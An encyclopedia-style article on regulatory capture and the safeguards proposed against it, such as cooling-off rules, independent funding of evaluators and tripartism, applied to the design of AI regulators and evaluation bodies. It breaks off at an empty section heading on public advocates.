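# Institutional safeguards against regulatory capture and their use in proposals for AI regulators

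## What regulatory capture is and how remedies are matched to it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars have used the idea since the 1950s to explain why an agency created to restrain an industry may come to serve it. Critics have seen capture in the regulation of American railways, airlines, banks and offshore oil, and more recently in the rules that governments are writing for artificial intelligence (AI). Many remedies are institutional, such as a waiting period before officials may join the industry, or a government office that argues for consumers. The right remedy depends on how the industry influenced the regulation, and on whether that influence caused the problem at all.

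The definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in the multidisciplinary essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. It requires the steering to be consistent or repeated, and it covers both the text of a law and its application. Carpenter and Moss were revising a 1971 theory by the economist George Stigler, who held that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, usually by keeping competitors out. In his account, small, organised groups with much at stake outbid a public whose members each lose too little to notice. He also inferred a law's purpose from its effects, and so presumed that whoever gained from a rule was behind it.

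Carpenter and Moss reject that inference because every rule helps somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find one. They think anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could refute, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Hardly any case meets this standard. The closest they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, and even there they call the proof elusive. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the volume, Wallach attributes the difficulty to how hard the public interest is to identify. He points out that one contributor infers capture at the US Department of Transportation from sustained business influence without saying what the public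 interest was. He argues that alleging capture lets people skip the harder job of showing that the policy is bad.

Stigler had in mind regulation that grows to shut out rivals. Firms can also use their influence to get rules that are too weak to serve the public interest, or that nobody enforces. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and suspect that it is now the more common kind. Firms can agree more easily on lowering costs for all of them than on barriers that help some and hurt the rest.

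### Routes of influence

Outright bribery is probably rare in the United States. Implicit exchanges are more common. An official who hopes to work in the industry one day has a reason to regulate it leniently, even without any explicit agreement. Carpenter and Moss mention a commissioner at the US telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice president at a regulated company. They treat the case as only a plausible example, because the sequence of events does not establish the commissioner's motive. Threats of lawsuits or political retaliation also appeal to officials' self-interest.

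Firms can influence an official who wants nothing from the industry by controlling the information the agency receives. They know their products and costs better than the agency does, so they can withhold data, share only the favorable parts, or send more than anyone has time to read.

Regulators can also be captured through a shared outlook, known as cultural capture, when they come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that serving it serves the public. They may not notice this happening. In his chapter of the volume, James Kwak says it arises because regulators identify with people in the industry, defer to high-status executives, and want to avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Cultural capture is hard to fit into Carpenter and Moss's definition, which still requires that firms set out to produce the effect. Kwak accepts that his cases may not meet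 that requirement.

The economist Luigi Zingales extends the idea of capture to the experts on whom agencies rely. Academic economists need data that only companies hold, and some would like a seat on a corporate board. If these incentives bias their published work toward business, even an incorruptible agency that trusts the work will favor business. Wallach thinks Zingales uses the word "capture" too broadly, since at one point he seems to count an economist as captured merely for taking political constraints into account when giving advice.

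A rule against taking industry jobs stops the prospect of such a job from influencing officials, but it does nothing about an official who never wanted one and thinks the way bankers do. For that case, Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and keeping "devil's advocates" inside the agency to argue the opposing view. If the experts favor the industry, the agency needs other experts, paid by someone other than the industry.

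### Weak and strong capture

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's concluding chapter in the same book, offers a simple test for how drastic the remedy should be. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, whether by lowering the benefits or raising the costs. Let η be the net benefit a regulation must deliver before it is preferable to the alternative. Without capture, the regulation is worth having as long as B − K stays above η. Capture is strong if it reverses that verdict, so that B − K − C falls below η, and weak if it does not.

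For example, a regulation with B = 100, K = 60 and η = 0 has a threshold of 40. If capture costs the public C = 25, the regulation still yields a net benefit of 15. Capture is weak in this case because the public, though worse off than it should be, is better off than with no rule. The sensible response is repair, since repeal would throw away the remaining 15. If C = 55, capture is strong: the net result is −15, and the public would gain from repeal. The options are then repair or repeal, and repair succeeds only if it brings C back under 40.

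The test measures harm to the public, not how thoroughly the industry dominates. If a very valuable rule has B = 100 and K = 5, capture could destroy 80 of its benefits and still be weak. For a marginal rule with B = 100 and K = 95, a loss of just over 5 is enough to make capture strong. Moss and Carpenter expect harm and dominance to go together in practice, though far from perfectly, and they suspect that strong capture is rare.

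"Remove" also needs care where the capture is corrosive. If the industry has weakened a safety rule, abolishing what remains gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter recommend replacement in such cases. They cite the US Department of the Interior's breakup of its Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France's replacement of its medicines agency after a drug scandal.

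The algebra is a sketch, and its quantities can't be measured directly. C is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the regulation would have achieved without the industry's interference. The test is useful because it requires people to state what they are comparing captured regulation with.

### The case for less regulation

Several writers on AI conclude instead that the best protection against captured rules is to have fewer rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators who want to regulate a fast-moving technology lack the knowledge to do it and must ask those who have it, chiefly the dominant firms. These firms recommend what they already do as "best practice", and smaller rivals struggle to comply.

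Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed to pass a statute to head it off, relying in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. When a new state agency began to write the detailed rules, the same large companies commented on drafts, funded white papers and hired former officials. Dickinson would leave AI mostly to general law, the old rules on fraud, contract and compensation for harm that courts adapt case by case.

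R Street, a think tank, adds a mechanism of capture that requires no bad faith. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which moral campaigners and profit-seekers support the same restriction for different reasons. Here the Baptists are sincere advocates of AI safety and the bootleggers are established AI developers, who gain if regulation raises their rivals' costs. R Street prefers private ordering, in which competing standards bodies, insurers and certifiers lose business if their assurances prove worthless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case against a central regulator. It also warns of pressure from outside the AI industry, including from lawyers, media companies, health care and education, whose incomes AI may threaten.

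Carpenter and Moss reply that the case for repeal treats capture as all or nothing. If most capture is weak, repeal does more harm than good. Deregulation can also be a result of capture, when the industry has lobbied for it. And agencies differ in how well they resist capture, which suggests that some defences work and that other agencies could copy them.

Carpenter and Moss accept that deregulation is sometimes the right remedy for capture. Wallach writes that the capture theory of the 1970s helped to dismantle controls on air fares, trucking and long-distance telephone calls, and that the public benefited. But the agencies behind those controls limited prices and market entry, and their rules protected incumbents almost by design. A licence that decides who may build an AI system would resemble those rules, but a duty to test a system for dangerous behaviour resembles them much less, so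 the precedent is a poor guide to testing duties.

Dickinson's own example supports the reply more than it supports his conclusion. He grants that the California act meaningfully expanded users' rights and prompted other jurisdictions to consider similar laws, which is close to weak capture. His stronger point is that courts and general law would still exist without an AI statute, so the baseline η may be well above zero. If general law alone would deliver a net benefit of 20 in the worked example, the threshold drops from 40 to 20, and a capture loss of 25 that looked tolerable becomes a reason to prefer the courts. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about the size of η, which nobody has measured.

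Some market-minded writers stop short of repeal. Calabria, writing in ProMarket after years in legislative and regulatory posts, recommends more checks and balances on agencies. He also thinks the standard economic models leave out the possibility that officials do not know what the right policy is.

### Diagnosis before remedy

A regulator's ignorance can be mistaken for capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty studies this problem in *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, with financial regulation as the leading case. He assumes a regulator that wants only what is good for the public but must get its knowledge from firms because the industry is so complex. Firms can use that dependence to obtain policies that favour them, so an outsider sees an agency that keeps siding with industry. Yet the policy may still be better for the public than the available alternatives, which are banning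 the activity or leaving it unregulated.

Where officials trade favours with firms, one established proposal is to divide oversight among several agencies. The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed why this can work: each agency holds only part of the information and has less discretion to abuse, and collusion becomes more expensive to arrange. But splitting a regulator that is short of expertise could make it worse, because each part would know even less and rely even more on industry. To address a shortage of expertise, McCarty recommends training and career paths for specialists that do not depend on the regulated firms.

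Wallach questions two of the assumptions behind the result: that a regulator could learn the true effects of a rule if it spent enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second looks especially doubtful for AI, where developers are often surprised by their own systems. The warning about remedies still holds, however, because dividing the agency adds no knowledge if the firms don't know the social costs either.

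AI safety institutes are one of two new kinds of body meant to supply some of the missing expertise on AI. They are government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems, usually without the power to license or fine. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is an example. An institute that cannot grant licences has little to offer an incumbent that wants to shut out rivals. But it may still depend on developers for access to unreleased systems, in which case its information comes through the companies it studies.

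An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private expert body, approved by a public authority, that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which government sets the goals and supervises perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. It also warns that private regulators, which sell their services to the companies they regulate, may cooperate with those companies to cheat on the government's goals.

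### What studies of AI policy have found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND and Harvard University, Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined how industry was influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February of that year with people from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing such systems. At the time, no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

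The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which includes arguing that regulation would lose the United States an arms race with China, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, meaning lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, academic capture in 10, and information management in 9. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

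The counts show how many interviews a route came up in, not how much it affected policy. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues state that they do not claim US AI policy has been captured. Most of their interviewees did not think it had been. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation and agreed widely on only one, preventing harm, which supports Wallach's complaint about the public interest. They mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, which is the danger R Street bases its case on. One of those three thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model already cost billions of dollars.

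In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They counted 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence on public discourse and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

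Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint list. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but 3 percent of the Reuters sample, so the totals cannot show how common lobbying is. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and do not claim that the mechanisms caused regulatory outcomes, though they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule, but that becomes capture only if the company also works to have the rule changed or left unenforced.

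## Cooling-off periods and independent funding

Regulators and private evaluators can both depend on the industry for income. A regulator may hope for an industry job after leaving government, and an evaluator may need the company it is judging to hire it again. Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do for a fixed time after they leave. Independent funding means someone other than the company chooses the evaluator and controls the money.

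### How a future job can change a regulator's behaviour

The prospect of an industry job may make an official either more lenient or tougher. Under the capture hypothesis, regulators go easy on firms that might hire them. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) calls the alternative the schooling hypothesis, under which regulators are tougher because demanding work builds the skill and reputation that firms pay for.

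Some evidence supports the schooling hypothesis. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college onwards. Those who moved between government and business enforced more strictly and managed more complex regulations than colleagues who did not. Earlier research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that its more aggressive trial lawyers were more likely to move to private firms.

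*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office favoured law firms that later hired them, granting those firms 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The study linked more than a million applications to the examiner who decided each one, the firm that filed it and the examiner's later employer.

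Several checks make an innocent explanation unlikely. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not simply pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them but never did, with grant rates 6.2 to 11 percent higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer also seem to have been worse, since they received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents.

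These findings are compatible because an official who is strict with the industry as a whole may still go easy on one prospective employer, and this would not show up in a comparison of officials' overall strictness. An AI regulator would be exposed to this favouritism because it would oversee a few companies that are also the obvious employers for its technical staff.

### What a cooling-off rule forbids

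The main American rule is section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Former employees of the executive branch may never lobby the government for someone else about a specific matter, such as a contract, on which they worked personally and substantially. If the matter was only pending under their responsibility during their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not lobby their former agency for anyone else about any matter. For cabinet members and others at the very top, the period is two years, and the ban also covers lobbying senior officials across the executive branch.

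The US Office of Government Ethics explains in its summary of the statute, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, that the law restricts what people can do for a new employer but not which employer they can join. A senior official at an AI agency could join a developer the day after resigning and help it prepare for the agency's tests, within the limits of confidentiality law, as long as someone else contacted the agency.

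The one-year ban also covers only senior officials, meaning those in certain listed posts or with basic pay of at least 86.5 percent of a set point on the government's executive pay scale. Patent examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, far below that threshold, so the ban does not cover the officials whose favouritism Tabakovic and Wollmann documented.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the pay cut-off to measure how much officials value a future in industry. Officials can avoid the ban by earning slightly too little to trigger it. In pay records for the whole federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021, the researchers found unusual clusters of staff just below the cut-off at 35 agencies. They estimate that 31 percent of staff at these agencies gave up about $11,000 each to stay below it, by passing up promotions or taking smaller rises. At the SEC, the clustering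 appeared only after the ban began to cover its staff in 2013, which suggests that staff were responding to the ban.

The figures depend on the method. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a business school's summary of an earlier draft, reports 13 agencies and a pay sacrifice of $4,000, but again finds that about a third of staff respond. The link to lenient regulation is less certain. Agencies with clustering imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that whatever leads staff to hold down their pay could also explain the lighter rules.

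### Effects and costs of the rules

Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, tested whether revolving-door laws change what regulators decide. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Law and Long compared electricity prices in states with and without them between 1960 and 1996. State commissions regulate these prices, and a commission that favours the utilities would presumably allow higher ones. Industrial prices were 5 to 9 percent lower in the first four years after a law passed. There was no clear effect on industrial prices from the fifth year onward, or on household and commercial prices at any point.

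Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks. By the same measure, industrial prices in these states were already 3 to 4 percent lower in the five years before the laws, although that gap was not statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that utilities eventually had to pass on rising costs. They also suspect that utilities found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions and heavier lobbying, in which case the laws mostly changed how utilities exerted influence.

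Research on local government borrowing is more encouraging. The economists Brancaccio and Kang studied state laws that restrict the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds. They found, according to *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026), that the bonds became less complex, which suggests that the banks underwriting them had lost some influence.

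Fisman and colleagues studied how cooling-off laws affect who runs for state legislatures. The laws cut the chance that a departing legislator registered as a lobbyist within a year from 6.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. But the number of new candidates also fell, by about 15 percent, and moderates were more likely to stay away than people with stronger ideological views. Politicians with strong convictions have reasons to serve that a lobbying ban does not affect.

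Law and Long's data on 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005 offer a closer comparison for regulators than data on legislators. Commissioners whom the law barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than others and were 40 percentage points less likely to move into the private sector. That restriction is narrow, so even modest rules may have drawbacks. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), Law and Long also found less expertise among commissioners in states with revolving-door laws. However, the sample is small, and the finding on length of service conflicts with Fisman and colleagues' study, in which legislators stayed longer under the laws.

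Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that the federal ban deters far fewer recruits. Using a model built from their pay data, they estimated that abolishing the ban would raise recruitment by 0.1 percent and leniency by 1.3 percent. If they are right, the ban also does little to reduce leniency.

An AI agency could lose more recruits than that average implies, because it hires from a small pool of specialists whom developers also want. Section 207 lets the director of the Office of Government Ethics waive the one-year ban for certain posts if the ban makes qualified staff unduly hard to find and a waiver would not create a risk of undue influence. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their findings alone do not justify a cooling-off period for patent examiners, because it could put off talented applicants and because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

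General rules for public servants already cover staff at the main government AI bodies. Section 207 covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce. The one-year ban also applies to people whom companies lend to federal agencies under an official exchange programme, whatever their pay. In Britain, departing civil servants may need approval for an outside job. The European Union requires its former officials to report new jobs for two years after leaving. This includes officials from the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

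### Taxes and compulsory fees

All three bodies are publicly funded, so a developer cannot punish them for a bad result by taking its fees elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

Companies can still withhold cooperation. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, reviews the research on AI safety institutes and concludes that they depend on political backing and the industry's goodwill. Leading developers trust the British institute enough to let it test models before release, but no law guarantees that access. Bollinger and colleagues warn that such closeness creates a risk of capture and weakens the appetite for tougher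 enforcement. They want lasting funding from outside the industry for independent monitoring, and Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for work on AI. Such funding would help outside monitors more than the institutes, which already have public money and mainly lack a legal right to see the models.

A government can also charge the industry for its own regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new medicines. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a precedent for AI. The companies that profit from a product pay for checking it, and they cannot choose a more lenient reviewer because the FDA makes the decision.

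But the drug fees came with target dates for decisions. Congress must also renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. An agency that relies on the money therefore has a reason to keep the companies satisfied with its speed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Haste is a plausible cause, though difficult cases may also be more likely to take until the deadline. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by collecting compulsory fees without promising decisions by a certain date.

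### When the company hires its own judge

Paying an evaluator does more damage when the company also picks the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess the risk of the mortgage-backed securities the banks had assembled. If one agency refused to award the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues recount that agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. Like the private certifiers that R Street favours, the rating agencies had reputations to protect, but investors discovered the problem too late to avoid the damage.

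The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission private pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly selected some plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the existing one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

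Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors in the reformed group reported more truthfully and wrongly passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants then reduced their pollution, which matters most for policy because it means that honest audits changed the companies' behaviour as well as the audit reports.

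Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than the danger posed by an AI system. A second inspector can test the same chimney with the same instrument, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous, and neither may have a reliable way to measure the danger.

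### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for IVOs, the approved private bodies that would check AI systems. All four authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence. Their field would gain from a law that made companies pay for evaluations, though their plan would deny evaluators some profitable work.

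The law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their systems are likely to need. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. The administrator would operate under the body that approves IVOs but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs could take part. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. Kalkar and colleagues model much of this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, is funded by compulsory fees and is supervised by the SEC.

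To win a job, an IVO would submit a plan for the evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first judge the bids on expertise and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator could rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The IVO would receive its fee in stages as it completed the work, with no bonus for a favourable verdict or for reporting more failures.

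Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and retesting systems. The reserve would be released when there was documented evidence of a problem, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the new work. This is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Without a reserve, a regulator that doubted a result would have to find money for a second opinion when the company was most opposed to one.

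IVOs could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Without a ban like this, a company that had lost the power to choose its evaluator could still reward a lenient one with a consulting contract. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude individual evaluators who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do.

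Under this design, every IVO's income would depend on the administrator, so companies seeking influence would need to win over only one office. The committee's discretion makes this easier, and a lottery among qualified bidders would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. The fund also does not address the revolving door, since an evaluator's employees may still hope to join the developer. That hope may influence them less than the fee does. In research on corporate credit ratings that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, analysts gave higher ratings to firms they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

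The plan works only if companies are required to pay. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board needs Meta to keep adding to the trust.

### Current practice in AI

AI evaluation today is closer to the credit rating system than to Gujarat's reform. Companies usually decide whether to admit an outside evaluator, and often choose and pay the evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed independent evaluators in their organisations with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluations. Embedded evaluators should see more than outsiders do, and sooner. But they will also work every day beside the people whose systems they judge,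 which is the kind of contact that Kwak thinks leads to cultural capture.

Leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call this a "voluntary accord", regard it as self-regulation, and warn that it could devalue independent verification. An evaluator who reports problems risks losing the client, as rating agencies did when they gave low ratings.

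A government could remove that risk without first creating a pooled fund. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm pays, but the authority may appoint the reviewer itself. An AI regulator with the same power could choose the evaluator and still require the developer to pay.

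## Tripartism and public advocates

Cooling-off periods, independent funding and the rotation of inspectors between sites all loosen the ties between regulators and companies. But some of those ties are useful. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe a bargain in which an inspector overlooks technical breaches and the company does more to reduce harm than the rules demand. The bargain depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other again and on the inspector having the discretion to overlook breaches. The same conditions encourage capture and corruption. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulators and found fewer prosecutions where an agency oversaw few companies, sent the same inspectors back to them and hired from the industry. That pattern could reflect healthy cooperation or capture.

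An AI regulator would face the dilemma acutely, because it would deal with only a handful of developers and detailed rules would soon be out of date. Ayres and Braithwaite address the dilemma with tripartism, which lets the regulator keep its discretion and its long relationships with firms but adds a public interest group as a full third party.

### What the third party can do

Tripartism gives a public interest group and all its members access to all the regulator's information, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. In workplace safety, the simplest example, union safety representatives would accompany the inspector, question managers at the closing meeting and receive the inspection report. If the inspector failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representatives could go to court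 themselves.

The rights depend on one another. Without information, a group can't tell a sensible compromise from a sell-out, and the other parties can ignore a group that can't sue them. American law has often offered less. Regulation (1979), a policy magazine, recounts a ruling that the Federal Communications Commission acted arbitrarily if it refused to let representatives of the listening public intervene in its proceedings. But a right to intervene in formal proceedings doesn't admit a group to the private meetings where regulators and companies make deals.

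Ayres and Braithwaite allow the group to be self-interested, as long as it is the body best able to contest the public interest behind a particular law. Car rental companies might police a law on car quality, and flour millers might challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2019) goes further and argues that when powerful interests block justified regulation, legislators may do best to create or strengthen groups that will profit from that regulation. AI evaluation companies are an obvious candidate, though they would profit from more evaluation whether or not it made anyone safer.

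A company may try to capture the group as well. Adding a second group to monitor the first would repeat the problem, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the threat of replacement, which they call contestable guardianship. The idea comes from the economics of contestable markets, in which a monopolist keeps prices low because a rival could enter at any time. Rival groups would compete for the role, and rival leaders would compete within each group. Most members would never read the documents, but the threat would still work if a few might read them and could make trouble for a captured leader.

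Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), an article that preceded the book, gives an example from Australian product standards. A consumer federation that Braithwaite once headed had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees. The standards body was still expected to warn it when a new standard raised consumer issues, because the federation would probably have found out later and caused political trouble. The article also mentions two proposals for deciding which group gets the seat. Political parties could name their choices in election platforms, or citizens could direct public money to groups through vouchers.

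### The capture game

The formal argument builds on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory and a pollution agency each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, the factory spends $2 million on a cleaner process and removes 100 tons of sulphur. If the factory cheats a lenient agency, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the agency accepts the cleaner process and then also insists on the legally required scrubber, the factory spends $4 million and removes 125 tons. If neither cooperates, the factory spends $3 million and removes 75 tons. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer the result when both cooperate to the result when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the players can reach cooperation if they meet repeatedly and each punishes the other's last offence.

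Ayres and Braithwaite give the agency and the firm the same scale of payoffs: T for exploiting a cooperative partner, R when both cooperate, P when neither does, and S for being exploited, with T > R > P > S. They represent capture by α, the weight the agency puts on the firm's payoff. A captured agency maximises αV(firm) + (1 − α)V(agency), where V is each party's payoff.

If the company evades the law, an agency that lets it go receives αT + (1 − α)S, and one that punishes it receives P. The agency therefore tolerates evasion when α > (P − S)/(T − S). If the company complies, an agency that harasses it, like the one that demanded the scrubber, receives αS + (1 − α)T, and one that leaves it alone receives R. The agency therefore stops harassing when α > (T − R)/(T − S). Capture thus has a bad effect and a good one, and the payoffs determine which comes first as α rises.

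| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Tolerates evasion above | Stops harassment above | Result at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | The company evades and the agency lets it |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.2 | The company complies and the agency leaves it alone |

With the first set of payoffs, the agency gains only 1 by punishing a cheat, so a little sympathy for the company is enough to stop the punishment. With the second set, the agency gains 3 by punishing a cheat but only 1 by harassing a company instead of cooperating with it. Some sympathy then ends the harassment, and it would take much more to stop the agency from punishing cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition it would not be capture, because it moves policy toward the public interest.

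Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that capture is desirable up to α = 0.5, where the agency weighs the company's interests equally with its own. This conclusion holds for the second set of payoffs but not for the first, where companies can cheat freely once α passes 0.2. It requires 2P > T + S, meaning the two sides together lose more from tolerated evasion than from joint hostility. Ayres and Braithwaite think this condition is likely to hold in many areas of regulation, including pollution, where evasion probably harms the community more than it benefits the company. No one knows whether it holds for AI.

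### How a third player changes the outcome

A group with standing can enforce the law when the agency won't. If the agency's α is 0.7 and the group's is 0.1, evasion fails under either set of payoffs, because the least captured party can still go to court. A company that wants to cheat must therefore capture the agency and every group, so its costs rise with each group while its gain stays the same. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, a company that moves from cooperation to tolerated evasion gains 1. If it costs 0.8 to capture each body, capturing the agency alone is worthwhile, but capturing the agency and one group costs 1.6, which is more than the gain. Some activists can't be bought, and under contestable guardianship new groups can form to replace the captured ones.

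The same arithmetic also works against efficient capture. A group with α = 0 would sue a complying company because it prefers 5 to 4, even if the agency were content. Ayres and Braithwaite worry most about such overzealous groups. Activists may care about looking uncompromising, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donors if it becomes conciliatory.

Ayres and Braithwaite answer that exclusion causes much of the zealotry. A group with no access settles for symbolic victories because it cannot deliver real ones, and it attacks companies indiscriminately because it cannot tell which are complying. Even a fully informed group does better by attacking if it will deal with a company only once, so it must also expect to deal with the company again. They would also restrain groups through a judge who can reject weak cases and a shared culture that disapproves of harassing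 cooperative companies as much as it disapproves of letting cheats go.

The evidence Ayres and Braithwaite cite is thin. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where workers filed more complaints, but poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and filing a complaint gives workers far less influence than taking part in decisions. Joseph Rees studied joint safety committees of workers and managers and found that the committees settled most problems quickly, without consulting the rulebook. In serious disputes, however, managers sometimes imposed their reading of the rules and workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude from this and similar research that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones.

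### Whose interest does the group serve?

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 article in *Critical Review*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence. It concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

Ayres and Braithwaite already concede part of this in their book. They describe how Australian car manufacturers and unions together secured high tariffs at consumers' expense, and they doubt that one consumer representative would have changed that. Their best reply compares tripartism with negotiation between only the regulator and the company. There, the regulator asks for what the law requires, the company asks for less, and the compromise falls short of the law. A group that asks for more than the law requires moves the compromise closer to it. The group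 would make the result worse only if its demand exceeded the law's requirements by more than twice as much as the company's fell short of them, and if it also had as much power as the company.

The argument for tripartism is good when the third party helps to enforce a law whose aims are settled, but weaker when people disagree about what the law is for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly disagreed about the goals of AI regulation, so whichever group held the seat would help to decide which goals counted. A union worried about jobs, for example, would push for very different goals from an organisation worried about bioweapons.

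### Public advocates and funded citizen groups

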